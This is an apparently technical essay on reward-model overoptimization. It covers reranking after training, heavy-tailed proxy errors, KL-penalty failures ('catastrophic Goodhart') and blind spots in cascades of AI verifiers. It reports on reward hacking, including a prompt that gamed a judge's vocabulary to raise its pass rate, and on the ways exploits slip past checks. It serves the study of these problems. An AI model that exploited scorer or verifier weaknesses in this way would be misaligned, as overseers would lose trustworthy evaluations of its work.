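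How much the reranker adds depends on how much variation remains after training. The ideal tilt of a normal distribution leaves its spread unchanged, but real training tends to narrow it. *The Best of N Worlds* (2025) cites evidence that gains in single-answer quality usually come with a loss of diversity, which lowers the chance that at least one of many attempts succeeds.

In the extreme case, training pushes every answer to the same score. If the goal and the error each have variance 1, the goal still varies among those answers, with variance 0.5. Selecting again with the reward model used in training would amount to choosing at random. Picking the best of 16 with a fresh reward model of equal quality would raise the goal by about 0.7 points on average.

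With less convenient errors, reuse can do outright harm. Wahi works through an example with five possible outputs, a to e. Output c is the best, worth 0.9, and the starting policy produces it 16% of the time. Proxy A gives its highest scores to d and e, which are rare and worth only 0.4 and 0.1. Proxy B gives its highest score to a, which is common and worthless, and ranks c second. Wahi applies training and selection separately. Chaining them, with training at β = 1/6 (close to the peak for proxy A) and then best-of-16, gives:

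| Procedure | Average true worth |
|---|---|
| Starting policy | 0.31 |
| Best-of-16 by A | 0.63 |
| Training on A | 0.67 |
| Training on A, then best-of-16 by A | 0.22 |
| Best-of-16 by B | 0.00 |
| Training on A, then best-of-16 by B | 0.72 |

Each stage using proxy A roughly doubles the average worth when used alone, but together they leave it below the starting point. Proxy B is useless alone but works well as a second stage, because training on A has already cut the share of output a from 50% to 1.4%. B's one large mistake, which is about a, therefore rarely matters, and B correctly ranks d and e below c.

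*WebGPT* (2021) was an early test of reinforcement learning and best-of-64 selection, separately and together, on a version of GPT-3 that answered questions by searching the web. People preferred best-of-64 answers to those of a baseline model trained to imitate human demonstrations 68% of the time, and preferred answers from reinforcement learning to the baseline's 58% of the time. Combining the two methods offered little benefit over best-of-64 alone, and the main evaluations did not use reinforcement learning. The paper suggests two possible reasons for the small benefit: both methods optimized the same reward model, which is easy to overoptimize, and reinforcement learning reduced the variety of answers. *WebGPT* did not test reranking with a separate reward model, so its results don't distinguish between these reasons.

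*How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (Bhatnagar, 2026) used a separate scorer to select images. It took a version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium trained on a reward from an object detector, and had a vision-language model pick the best of 16 images for each of 398 prompts. This raised the share of correct images from 68.0% to 77.8%. The same picker raised the untrained model from 41.2% to 58.8%, so training had used up some of the possible gain from selection, but far from all of it. An image counted as correct only if two automatic judges, neither of them the picker, both passed it. Neither this experiment nor *WebGPT* compared a reused and a fresh reranker on the same trained model, so the size of the difference in practice is uncertain.

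Developers who know that a reranker will follow can also change the training. Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *InfAlign*, prove that for any later selection procedure, the best policy to hand over is the solution of an ordinary KL-penalized problem with a transformed reward. Their method has three steps:

1. Replace each score with u, the fraction of the starting policy's answers to the same prompt that it beats.
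2. Transform u to suit the reranker. For best-of-4 they use e¹⁰ᵘ, which rises more over the top tenth of answers than over the other nine tenths combined.
3. Train on the transformed reward in the usual way.

The steep transformation makes sense because the reranker keeps only the best answer, so poor answers do little harm. With best-of-4 at the end, the method's win rate against the starting model was up to 3% higher on helpfulness and up to 8% higher on summarization than the best earlier method's, as judged by a larger reward model.

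Training a model for best-of-n coordinates the pressure from training and reranking but doesn't reduce the error they share. *Compute Aligned Training* (2026) describes how this training rewards varied outputs, since a model may fail on all but one of its attempts as long as its outputs vary enough to produce one winner. If the reranker uses the training score, variation in the score's error produces winners just as variation in the goal does. A reranker with a fresh score would remove the reward for variation in the training score's error.

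### Auditing a selection

A developer cannot learn how good the selected answers are from the score that selected them. Scoring the winners again returns the same V + X, including the error that helped them win. With goal and error variance both 1, the best of 100 answers scores 3.55 on average, both at selection and when scored again, while its true value averages 1.77.

A fresh score has an error X′ that did not affect the selection. X′ therefore still averages zero among the winners, and their average fresh score equals their average true worth, 1.77. A single fresh score has an error with standard deviation 1, but the average over 400 prompts has a standard error of about 0.06. The fresh score doesn't need to be more accurate than the old one, but its error must be independent of the old error.

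*WebGPT* used this method to predict the results of best-of-n without collecting human ratings each time. One reward model chose the answers, and a validation model trained on a separate part of the data scored them. The predictions matched human preferences well for up to 64 draws. According to the paper, they would probably become too optimistic for large enough n, because the validation model would eventually be overoptimized as well. This implies that the two models share some of their mistakes, since fully independent errors would not cause this problem at any n.

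A fresh score also stops being fresh once developers use it for selection. If a developer compares twenty training runs by their validation scores and keeps the best, that choice is another stage of selection, and the chosen run's validation score is too high. Once monitoring data has become part of development, Wahi recommends a final evaluation set that nobody has touched. He also distinguishes new inputs from new evaluators. Testing on new prompts with the old judge can expose a system that has memorized its test cases, but it will miss a shortcut that works on that judge on any prompt. In one production system, a revised prompt adopted vocabulary that the judge scored highly and raised the judge's pass rate from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system's precision in identifying defects, measured separately, did not change.

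A different model does not necessarily provide a fresh score. Bhatnagar compared single images from a trained model with best-of-16 images that a vision-language model had picked from the untrained model's output, and had people and automatic judges assess which were correct. People put the trained model 5.5 points ahead. A judge built around an object detector, as the training reward was, put it 10.8 points ahead. A vision-language judge put the best-of-16 images 0.5 points ahead. Compared with people, each automatic judge favoured the images selected by a scorer of its own kind. The vision-language judge accepted 34.7% of the picker's wrong images but only 18.8% of the trained model's. Two other vision-language judges, one from another model family and one four times as large, showed the same pattern.

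## Heavy-tailed errors and errors that multiply

Most of the calculations so far have used normal errors, whose extreme values are very rare. A normal error with standard deviation 1 exceeds 3 about once in 740 answers and exceeds 10 about once in 10²³. A scoring model with a loophole may instead be accurate on nearly every answer but overrate one by a thousand points.

A power law is a simple model of such errors. Suppose the chance of an error above x is 1/x^1.5, for any x of at least 1. Then one answer in 32 has an error above 10, and one in 1,000 has an error above 100. The number 1.5 is the tail exponent, and a smaller exponent makes extreme errors more common.

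Kwa and colleagues define an error as heavy-tailed if, for every t > 0,

e^(tx) × P(X > x) → ∞ as x → ∞.

Power-law errors satisfy this condition, and so do log-normal errors, whose logarithm is normally distributed. Normal and exponential errors are light-tailed. An error with a maximum cannot be heavy-tailed, and a language model with a limited context has only finitely many possible answers, so its error has a maximum. The definition is still useful if the error can become large enough and a heavy-tailed distribution fits it well over its range.

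### One large error instead of many small ones

If two independent normal errors with standard deviation 1 add up to 8, they probably contributed about equally. The combination of 4 and 4 is e¹⁶, or about 9 million, times as likely as 8 and 0. If the errors instead follow a power law, a large total almost always comes mostly from one of them. With an exponent of 1.5, for example, the chance that at least one of two errors exceeds 100 is about 2 in 1,000, while the chance that both exceed 50 is about 8 in a million.

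For most heavy-tailed distributions that arise in practice, the chance that the sum of two errors exceeds x approaches twice the chance that a single error does. Mathematicians call such distributions subexponential. In a nested chain with k such links, the same reasoning gives, for large x,

P(X₁ + … + X_k > x) ≈ P(X₁ > x) + … + P(X_k > x).

The links' chances of a huge error add up, and the link with the heaviest tail contributes nearly all of the total. If the raters' errors have a tail exponent of 1.5 and the reward model's errors have an exponent of 3, the raters' errors have a one in a thousand chance of exceeding 100, and the reward model's have a one in a million chance. Making the reward model more accurate would hardly change the risk of a huge error in the final score.

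The approximation fails for normal errors, because many small errors can add up to a large total. Ten links with normal errors of standard deviation 1 produce a total above 10 about once in 1,300 answers, even though a single link almost never produces an error that large.

Heavy tails can also change how fast the typical error grows. With tail exponent α, about k/x^α of k errors exceed a large value x, so the largest is around k^(1/α). For exponents between 1 and 2, the sum grows at the same rate after subtracting its mean. With an exponent of 1.5, ten links raise the typical error about 4.6-fold, compared with 3.2-fold for ordinary noise, and a hundred links raise it about 22-fold instead of tenfold. The variance is infinite for these exponents, so a developer can't add variances or multiply correlations along the chain. If the exponent is above 2, the typical error grows as √k again, but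 huge totals still come mostly from one link.

Averaging several judges is less effective for the same reason. Averaging ten judges whose errors have an exponent of 1.5 divides the typical error by about 2.2 instead of 3.2. With three judges, the chance that the average error exceeds 100 is one in 1,700, not much better than one in 1,000 for a single judge. The median of the three is much safer because it exceeds 100 only if at least two judges have errors above 100 on the same answer, which happens about three times in a million if their errors are independent.

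### Selecting for a high score

Selection works if good answers are more likely than ordinary ones to reach a high score. The table compares an answer worth two points more than average with an average answer. Each entry shows how many times as likely the better answer is to score above the threshold.

| Distribution of the error | Threshold 10 | Threshold 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation 1 | 80 million | 10⁸⁶ |
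| Exponential, mean 1 | 7.4 | 7.4 |
| Power law, exponent 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.03 |

Raising the threshold strengthens the evidence that an answer is good if errors are normal, leaves it unchanged if they are exponential, and eliminates it if they follow a power law.

Kwa and colleagues prove two extreme cases for an error that is independent of the goal. If the error is subexponential and the goal has a sufficiently lighter tail, the average goal value among answers scoring above t returns to its average before selection as t rises, because selecting for higher scores then selects only for large errors. If the error's tail shrinks faster than any exponential and the goal has no upper limit, the average goal value grows without limit.

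Gui and colleagues cover all three cases for best-of-n with a bounded goal. Suppose half of a policy's answers are correct, and the score is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, plus independent error. With normal error, accuracy approaches 100% as n grows. With Laplace error (a two-sided exponential) of scale 1, a correct answer is at most e times as likely as a wrong one to reach a given high score, so accuracy levels off at e/(1 + e), or about 73%. With heavy-tailed error, accuracy first rises and then returns to 50%.

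El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call the plateau a weak Goodhart's law, because further optimization is useless, and the decline a strong one, because further optimization does harm. Under the strong law, score and goal become negatively correlated among the top answers. For example, if errors follow a power law with a tail exponent of 2.5, errors above any level x average 1.67x. A worthless answer needs an error above 10 to score above 10, and the worthless answers that do so score 16.7 on average. An answer worth 1 needs an error above only 9, so those that score above 10 average 16. Among all answers scoring above 10, a higher score is therefore a sign of a worse answer.

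The decline can begin early. For a goal spread evenly between two limits and a power-law error, El-Mhamdi and Hoang estimate that selection may become counterproductive once it keeps less than a fraction √(1/ρ² − 1) of the candidates, where ρ is the correlation between proxy and goal. With a correlation of 0.9, selection could keep the top half but not much less. Keeping only the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. But this estimate depends heavily on the goal's distribution. In one of their examples, the goal also followed a power law, with a lighter tail than the error, and the decline began only when selection kept about one candidate in four million. If the goal has a heavier tail than the error, the proxy becomes more reliable at the top, because the highest scores come from exceptionally good candidates.

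In simulations by Gui and colleagues, the goal did not decline with normal error. When the errors came from Student's t distribution, which has power-law tails, the goal declined at all six correlation levels for exponents between 2.5 and 6. A higher correlation only delayed the decline and made it smaller. With an exponent of 30, the goal was still rising at 512 draws, although the theorem guarantees that it will eventually fall. A developer who sees the goal rise over the first few hundred draws therefore has no evidence about what happens after thousands.

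### Why a KL penalty may not help

When errors are heavy-tailed, a KL penalty can do almost nothing to discourage extreme behaviour. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the score is heavy-tailed under the starting policy, another policy can have an arbitrarily high average score with a KL divergence from the starting policy arbitrarily close to zero. To build one, they raise the probability of scoring above a threshold t to c/t, for a chosen constant c. This adds at least about c to the average score, while the divergence shrinks to zero as t grows.

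With a tail exponent of 1.5, c = 10 and t = 1 million, the new policy produces a score above a million once in 100,000 answers, compared with once in a billion for the starting policy. The average score rises by about 30 points, and the KL divergence is less than 0.0001 nats. Raising the average of a standard normal error by 30 would require a KL divergence of 450 nats.

If the goal is light-tailed, such a small divergence can barely change its average. The policy then has an enormous score but does no better on the goal than the starting policy. Kwa and colleagues call this loss of the whole benefit of optimization "catastrophic Goodhart". The result does not require the error to be independent of the goal, but its reassuring counterpart does. If the goal and the error are independent and light-tailed, and the goal has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty raises the goal without limit.

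The theorem shows that such policies exist, but training may not find them. Exponential tilting can't predict which policy training will find, because its normalizing constant, the average of exp(U/β), is infinite when U is heavy-tailed. No optimal policy then exists, so the outcome depends on the training algorithm. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the score and the divergence would both keep growing, which might still improve the goal. They are more worried about training that holds the KL divergence at a fixed target. To raise the score further, the policy must then make its exploits more extreme and offset the added divergence by exploiting less often or by letting the quality of its other answers fall. Once exploits supply most of the score, giving up quality lowers the score less than exploiting less often would.

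Limiting the reward to a fixed range prevents this kind of failure, but it can distort a goal that really has extreme values. A stock-trading agent rewarded on clipped profits can receive the same penalty for a large loss as for a ruinous one. Rescaling the scores without changing their order doesn't help best-of-n, because the same answer still scores highest.

*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes a different penalty, the Rényi divergence. KL divergence averages the logarithms of the probability ratios, whereas the Rényi divergence of order 2 takes the logarithm of the average ratio, so a few answers that have become far more likely can dominate it. Suppose the chance of a score above x is e^(−√x), which is heavy-tailed but lighter than a power law. Kwa and colleagues' construction with c = 10 and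 t = 10,000 then gives a KL divergence of about 0.09 nats but a Rényi divergence of 86 nats.

Zhang and colleagues prove a guarantee for tails of the form e^(−x^θ), for any positive θ, but not for power laws. With a power-law exponent of 1.5, the order-2 penalty does not rule out the same construction either, because the penalty on it, log(1 + c²/√t), also shrinks to zero.

To test the penalty, Zhang and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on reward scores raised to the 6th, 8th or 10th power with their original signs kept, which makes the tail heavy without changing the order of the scores. They used a stronger reward model's score to represent the goal. Under a KL penalty, that score rose and then collapsed, while under Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10 it usually rose and levelled off.

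Zhang and colleagues also prove that best-of-n raises the average score by at most an amount proportional to (log n)^(1/θ). With θ = 2, as for a normal score, going from 100 to 10,000 draws multiplies this bound by about 1.4. With θ = 0.5, it multiplies the bound by four. They conclude that best-of-n avoids severe catastrophic Goodhart, but their bound applies to the score, so the goal can still fall back to its original average, as in Gui and colleagues' theorem.

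### Errors that depend on the goal

An error that is independent of the goal can't make best-of-n worse than choosing at random, however heavy the error's tail. Every answer's error comes from the same distribution, so a better answer is always at least as likely to be chosen as a worse one.

The guarantee for light-tailed errors can fail when the error depends on the goal, even if that dependence makes the proxy more accurate. Kwa and colleagues start with a standard normal goal and an independent normal error with variance 4, for which harder selection raises the goal without limit. They then remove the error from every answer whose true value is more than one point from the average. The proxy becomes more accurate and remains unbiased at every value of the goal, but harder selection no longer keeps raising the goal. A proxy score of 10 is far more likely to come from an answer worth about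 1 with an error of about 9, which is 4.5 standard deviations, than from an answer worth 10, which is ten standard deviations above average. The paper gives the goal's limiting average as 0, while working through the example gives 1, the top of the range where errors remain, but the goal stops growing in either case.

The goal value can also fall without limit. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct an error that has the same mean and variance at every goal value, but a slightly heavier tail for worse answers. Checking the error's bias and variance would not reveal the problem. As selection becomes stricter, the highest scores come from the answers with the heaviest error tails, and the average goal value goes to minus infinity.

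Majka and El-Mhamdi describe a case in which the decline can be calculated. The goal, an answer's worth, has an exponential distribution with a mean of 1 and a minimum of 0. The error follows a power law, and large errors occur mainly on answers of little worth. In this model, the average worth of answers with an error above x equals the fraction of answers with such errors. At high thresholds, the error makes up nearly all of the score. The top 1% of answers by score are therefore worth about 0.01 on average, and the top 0.1% about 0.001.

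Majka and El-Mhamdi note that, at the same score threshold, the goal falls faster when the error has a lighter tail. The apparent conflict with everything above arises because fewer answers pass that threshold when the tail is lighter. If one instead keeps the same fraction of answers, the decline is nearly the same for every tail exponent.

### A second stage after a heavy-tailed first stage

Suppose a first stage keeps the top 0.1% of answers by one score, and a second stage picks the best of 100 survivors using a fresh score. The goal is normal with variance 1, and the fresh score has an independent normal error with variance 1. The result depends on the error in the first score:

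| First stage | Average worth of survivors | Average worth of final choice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1.77 |
| Score with power-law error, exponent 1.5 | 0.02 | 1.79 |
| Score with normal error, variance 1 | 2.38 | about 3.5 |

With power-law error, the first stage discards 999 of every 1,000 answers and leaves a nearly random sample, so the second stage starts almost from the beginning. The only loss is the discarded candidates, because the survivors vary in quality as much as the original answers did. If the second stage reused the first score, it would select for even larger errors.

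A harmful dependence leaves the second stage worse off, because fresh information about the goal can help only if the first stage lets some good answers through. In Majka and El-Mhamdi's model, the top 0.1% of answers by score are worth about 0.001 on average and are nearly all alike. Even a perfect second score that picked the best of 100 of these survivors would find an answer worth only about 0.005, while the same score applied to 100 of the original answers would find one worth about 5.2.

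When the first score is heavy-tailed, a milder first stage is therefore often better, because it can achieve most of the early gain and leave the rest of the selection to the second score.

### Errors that act as factors

Some errors scale the score instead of shifting it. A judge who overrates confident answers by 20% adds 2 points to an answer worth 10 and 20 points to an answer worth 100. If the goal is positive and each link multiplies the score by its own factor F, then

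log U_k = log V + log F₁ + … + log F_k.

The logarithms of the factors add up as ordinary errors do, so the errors in the score itself compound. Suppose the log errors are independent and have a standard deviation of 0.2, so each link is typically off by about 20%. After ten links, the standard deviation of the log error is 0.2 × √10, or about 0.63, and the score is typically off by a factor of 1.9 in either direction. A bias that all links share grows faster. If each of ten links overrates an answer by 10%, the final score is 2.6 times too high.

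When the log errors are normal, the combined factor is log-normal and therefore heavy-tailed. Whether the heavy tail does harm depends on the optimizer. Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, which is the same for U and log U. On the log scale the error is normal, so if it is independent of the goal, higher scores still indicate better answers. KL-penalized training uses the size of the score, so the heavy tail can harm it.

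Multiplicative errors are more dangerous when the goal can be negative. Gui and colleagues consider a score equal to R × (1 + ε), where R is the goal and ε is normal. Suppose R ranges from −2 to 1 and ε has a standard deviation of 1. The best answer scores 10 if ε = 9. The worst answer scores 10 if ε = −6, because 1 + ε is then negative and reverses the sign of R. The second case is billions of times more likely, so best-of-n converges on the worst answer as n grows.

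A chain of factors can also produce a heavy tail from light-tailed parts. Suppose an answer has an unusual feature, a judge responds to the feature with some strength, and the reward model responds to the judge's preference with some strength. If the resulting error is the product of these three quantities, and they are independent standard normal variables, then one way for it to exceed x is for each factor to exceed the cube root of x. Therefore

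P(N₁N₂N₃ > x) ≥ P(N > x^(1/3))³ ≈ exp(−1.5 × x^(2/3)),

leaving out factors that change more slowly. Since x^(2/3) grows more slowly than x, multiplying by e^(tx) sends this expression to infinity for every positive t, so the product is heavy-tailed. The product has a standard deviation of 1, as each factor does, but it exceeds 20 at least once in 27 million answers. A normal error with the same standard deviation would do so about once in 10⁸⁸.

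The same calculation for a product of two factors gives a tail of about e^(−x), which is still light. A third factor makes the tail heavy, and each further factor makes it heavier. So if the links multiply one another's errors, checking that every link has light-tailed errors doesn't show that the combined error is light-tailed.

### Tails in real reward models

Kwa and colleagues scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each of two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. They also used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. Pythia's scores on random tokens and Starling's scores on the Llama texts were roughly normally distributed. One outlier made the distribution of Starling's scores on random tokens ambiguous.

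Random samples rarely reach the far tail, so they also searched for token sequences that Starling would score highly. The best one they found scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for ordinary text, and was extremely improbable under the Llama model. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would move 13 nats from the starting policy but gain only about 0.02 points of average reward. These results suggest that Starling's score is light-tailed, and therefore that its error is too, though the search covered only a tiny part of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences.

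If these models are typical, heavy tails don't explain the declines that Gao and colleagues observed with their own reward models. Kwa and colleagues think dependence between error and goal is the more likely cause. Optimization may also create a heavy tail that doesn't appear on ordinary text. Zhang and colleagues note that open reward models often look light-tailed on ordinary prompts. But when they trained a policy to exploit weaknesses in one reward model under a KL penalty, the upper tail of that model's scores became much heavier than a normal distribution's.

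Gui and colleagues looked for failures of best-of-n by testing 13 reward models on each of five tasks, using a public collection with 32 answers per prompt. In 59 of the 65 combinations of model and task, the top eighth of answers by score was at least as accurate as the average answer. All six failures were on a Python programming task. One reward model, Eurus-RM-7B, worked best with two draws and lost 5.9 percentage points of accuracy by 32 draws. Three others did worse than random choice from the start, with losses of 7.6 to 17.1 points. Since independent error can't make selection worse than chance, these three must have had errors that depended on correctness. One of the three was a Starling 7B model, so light-tailed scores on chat text give little protection against failure on code.

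The shape of the score distribution alone was a poor guide to these failures. Gui and colleagues tried to predict where limiting the number of draws would help. The spread of the top scores did worse than guessing, but the measured accuracy of top-scoring answers was an excellent predictor, and ordinary ranking accuracy did about equally well. Both accuracy measures require answers whose correctness is known.

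*Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) tries to do without such labels. Its method estimates the tail of the scores for each prompt and selects more cautiously when the tail is heavy. However, the paper uses "heavy tail" differently, to mean that many answers score close to a fixed maximum.

Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, treat best-of-n as a contest between the highest-scoring correct answer and the highest-scoring wrong one. Let the scores of correct answers be normal with mean μ_c and standard deviation σ_c, and those of wrong answers normal with mean μ_w and standard deviation σ_w. The highest of n scores is roughly the mean plus √(2 log n) standard deviations. If correct answers score higher on average but wrong answers vary more, the wrong side catches up at

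n\* = exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)).

For example, the reward model RAMO gave correct answers to school mathematics problems an average score of −2.8 (standard deviation 0.70) and wrong answers an average of −4 (standard deviation 1.18). The formula gives a turning point of about 22 draws. This estimate is rough, because a more accurate value for the expected maximum moves the turning point to about 94 draws, and even that figure doesn't account for the share of correct answers or the skewed shape of the scores.

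Yano and colleagues found that scores varied more among wrong answers than among correct ones in 16 of 18 combinations of reward model and dataset, while correct answers had the higher average score in all 18. The formula implies that best-of-n should eventually fail in all 16. This is consistent with failures being rare in Gui and colleagues' data, because the turning point can be far beyond any practical number of draws. For a Skywork reward model based on Llama 8B, scoring the same mathematics answers as RAMO, the formula puts the turning point at about 10¹⁷ draws.

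They also turned the formula into a stopping rule that estimates the two distributions from unlabelled scores. With a budget of 8,192 draws and a reward model from the Allen Institute for AI, the rule cut compute by 32% and raised accuracy from 34.3% to 35.0%. With three Skywork models, it cut compute by 21% to 28% and barely changed accuracy.

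## Chains of pass-or-fail checks

Some stages pass or fail an answer instead of scoring it. For example, a test suite passes or fails a program, and an AI verifier may label a solution correct or incorrect. The next stage receives the answers that passed, but no information about how easily they passed. An answer gets through a chain of such checks only if every check accepts it. In the simplest case, each answer is either right or wrong.

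### Each check multiplies the odds

Suppose a model gives one right answer for every four wrong ones, so the odds of a right answer are 1 to 4. A check accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. A right answer is therefore three times as likely to pass as a wrong one. This ratio is the check's likelihood ratio, and it is also the factor by which the check multiplies the odds. For 1,000 answers and three such checks:

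| Checks passed | Right answers left | Wrong answers left | Odds of being right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 800 | 0.25 to 1 | 20% |
| 1 | 180 | 240 | 0.75 to 1 | 43% |
| 2 | 162 | 72 | 2.25 to 1 | 69% |
| 3 | 146 | 22 | 6.75 to 1 | 87% |

Aksu (2026), in *Odds Law*, proves the general rule. If L₁ to L_k are the likelihood ratios of k checks, then

odds after k checks = starting odds × L₁ × L₂ × … × L_k.

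The rule holds only if the checks' errors are independent among right answers and among wrong answers. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so each check in the example adds log 3, or about 1.1, to the log-odds. A check with a ratio of 1 adds nothing, and one with a ratio below 1 becomes useful if the developer reverses its verdicts.

Each added check also rejects some right answers. Three checks reject 27% of them. Eight checks would raise the odds above 1,000 to 1 but reject 57% of the right answers.

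*Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, 2026) measured how often AI verifiers passed solutions to mathematics problems without seeing the correct answers. On hard problems, GPT-4o mini accepted 42% of the wrong solutions from a model with 7 billion parameters. Even if it accepted every right solution, its likelihood ratio would be only 2.4. GPT-4.1 accepted only about 5% of the wrong solutions. It rejected 46% of all solutions when 39% were wrong, which implies that it rejected about 15% of the right ones. Its likelihood ratio was therefore about 17, higher than that of two of the example's checks combined. This estimate is rough because the 95% interval for the 5% figure runs from 2% to 12%.

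A verifier's likelihood ratio also depends on which model's answers it checks. On easier problems, GPT-4o mini accepted 12% of the wrong answers from a model with half a billion parameters and 55% of those from a model with 14 billion. Rajput and colleagues attribute the rise to stronger models making subtler mistakes.

### Retrying after a rejection

Many systems generate a new answer whenever a check rejects one. Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026) derive how much work this takes in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*. In the example, 16.7% of attempts pass all three checks, so the system needs about six attempts per accepted answer, or about 18 checks if it runs all three on every attempt.

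Retrying leaves the ratio of right to wrong answers at 6.75 to 1. With one attempt at each of 1,000 questions, the system returns 146 right answers, 22 wrong ones and nothing for the rest. If it retries until an answer passes, it returns 871 right answers and 129 wrong ones.

This calculation assumes that every attempt at every question has a 20% chance of being right. Suppose instead that the model always answers 200 of the questions correctly and never answers the other 800 correctly. With unlimited retries, a wrong answer to each of the 800 would eventually pass, and accuracy would fall back to 20%, the same as with no checks. Real models fall between these two cases. When Zhao and colleagues ran GPT-6 Astra on long chains of arithmetic, its error rate varied sharply from one step to another. Limiting the number of attempts makes a wrong answer less likely to pass on questions that the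 model can't answer.

Checks can also follow each step of a longer task. If an accepted step is wrong with probability q, and one wrong step ruins the task, then n steps succeed with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. With three checks per step, q is 12.9% in the example, and a ten-step task succeeds 25% of the time. Five checks per step raise the success rate to 85%, provided the checks' errors are independent.

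### Survivors are the errors that checks miss

Some wrong answers are more convincing than others, so a wrong answer that fools one check is more likely to fool the next. Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, models this by giving each wrong answer its own chance α of passing a check, and each right answer its own chance β. Given these chances, the verdicts on an answer are independent. The share of wrong answers that survive k checks is then the average of αᵏ, so

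odds after k checks = starting odds × (average of βᵏ) / (average of αᵏ).

If α varies, the average of αᵏ is larger than the k-th power of the average α. Suppose 5% of wrong answers pass every check and the others pass each check 26.3% of the time. The average pass rate is still 30%, and measuring any single check would reveal no difference. But 6.7% of wrong answers now survive three checks, compared with 2.7% under independence. Each entry below is the number of right answers for every wrong one:

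| Checks | Independent errors | 5% of wrong answers always pass | Same, but no right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| 3 | 6.75 | 2.7 | 3.7 |
| 4 | 20 | 3.0 | 4.6 |
| 5 | 61 | 2.9 | 4.9 |
| 10 | 14,800 | 1.7 | 5.0 |

The gains shrink because each check leaves fewer wrong answers that the next one can detect. The undetectable ones make up 5% of the wrong answers at the start, 17% after one check, 43% after two and 74% after three.

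Han calls such errors a blind spot. They cap the odds at the starting odds divided by the share of wrong answers that fall in the blind spot. Here the cap is 0.25/0.05, or 5 to 1, even if the checks never reject a right answer.

Gains also shrink when no wrong answer is certain to pass. Han describes the spread of α with a beta distribution, a flexible family of distributions between 0 and 1 with two parameters, a and b. After j checks, the surviving wrong answers pass the next one at a rate of

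(a + j)/(a + b + j).

With a = 0.7 and b = 1.63, wrong answers pass the first check 30% of the time, and those that remain pass the next four checks at rates of 51%, 62%, 69% and 74%. The correlation between two verdicts on the same wrong answer is 1/(a + b + 1), or 0.3. If half the answers are right initially and all the right ones pass, 1.8% of the answers left after ten checks are wrong. If the checks were independent, that share would be about six in a million. Over a long chain, the share of wrong answers falls as 1/kᵇ, where k is the number of checks, so doubling k divides the share by about three.

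A developer can estimate the correlation by sampling the generator's own wrong answers and getting two verdicts on each. Estimating the ceiling takes many more verdicts per answer. Han simulated one case in which 10% of wrong answers always passed and another in which that 10% passed 97% of the time. If half the answers are right at the start, accuracy cannot exceed 91% in the first case but has no cap in the second. Five verdicts per answer barely distinguished the two cases, but fifty did. Han tested the model only on simulated data.

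### When another check does harm

When 5% of wrong answers always pass and right answers pass 90% of the time, the odds that a surviving answer is right peak after four checks. A fifth check lowers the odds because the wrong answers that survive the first four pass it 94% of the time, compared with 90% for right answers. Another check raises the odds only if the surviving right answers are more likely to pass it than the surviving wrong ones.

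Over a very long chain, only answers that are almost certain to pass each check survive. Han therefore compares how common such answers are among right and wrong ones. Suppose the share of wrong answers whose pass rate is within a small distance d of 100% is proportional to d^b_w, and the corresponding share of right answers is proportional to d^b_r. A larger exponent means fewer near-certain passes. Apart from a constant, the log-odds after k checks change as (b_w − b_r) × log k, so that:

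- if b_w > b_r, more checks eventually always help;
- if b_w = b_r, the odds level off;
- if b_w < b_r, more checks eventually do harm, and the share of right answers among the survivors falls towards zero.

The average likelihood ratio doesn't appear in these conditions. It determines only whether the first check helps.

In Han's example, half the answers are right, and wrong answers have the same beta distribution as before. Right answers have a beta distribution with a = 8 and b = 4, so they pass the first check 67% of the time. The first check's likelihood ratio is 2.2. The survivors then pass at these rates:

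| Check | Surviving right answers that pass | Surviving wrong answers that pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.7% | 30.0% |
| 2 | 69.2% | 51.1% |
| 3 | 71.4% | 62.4% |
| 4 | 73.3% | 69.4% |
| 5 | 75.0% | 74.2% |
| 6 | 76.5% | 77.8% |

The two rates cross after about 4.3 checks, so the fifth check still helps slightly, and the sixth lowers the share of right answers among the survivors. That share rises from 69.0% after one check to 78.7% after five, then falls to 62% after twenty. If we assumed the checks were independent, we would predict 98.2% after five and almost 100% after twenty.

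Han suggests that with retries, false rejections would only cause delays. But Zhao and colleagues calculate that an accepted answer is equally likely to be correct with or without retries, so the decline remains.

Correlation has the opposite effect on right answers. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) discusses rules that diagnose a disease only if both tests are positive. Such a rule detects more sick patients if the tests tend to agree on the sick, and clears more healthy people if the tests tend to disagree on the healthy. In the same way, three checks that all reject the same 10% of right answers lose only 10%, instead of the 27% they would lose if they were independent. With the 5% blind spot, the odds would then rise towards 4.5 to 1 as checks are added, and never decline.

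### Noisy thresholds and a fixed acceptance rate

In many selection problems, quality is a matter of degree and the number of places is fixed. If only 5% of candidates can succeed, adding a stage forces the earlier stages to let more through. *Dynamic screening* (Lagziel and Lehrer, 2022) shows that this can make the final selection worse even when the added stage is more accurate.

Their example is a preventive treatment that a government can give to 5% of the population. People's true risk is spread evenly between 0 and 1. A basic test measures it with an error that is equally likely to be anything from −0.25 to +0.25. A new test is 20% more accurate, with errors from −0.2 to +0.2, but costs too much to give to everyone. The government therefore uses the basic test to choose the top 10% and the new test to choose half of those. The average risk of the people treated works out as follows:

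| Procedure | Average risk of those treated |
|---|---|
| Basic test alone, top 5% | 0.925 |
| Basic test for the top 10%, then new test for half of them | 0.922 |
| New test alone, top 5% | 0.933 |
| Perfect test, top 5% | 0.975 |

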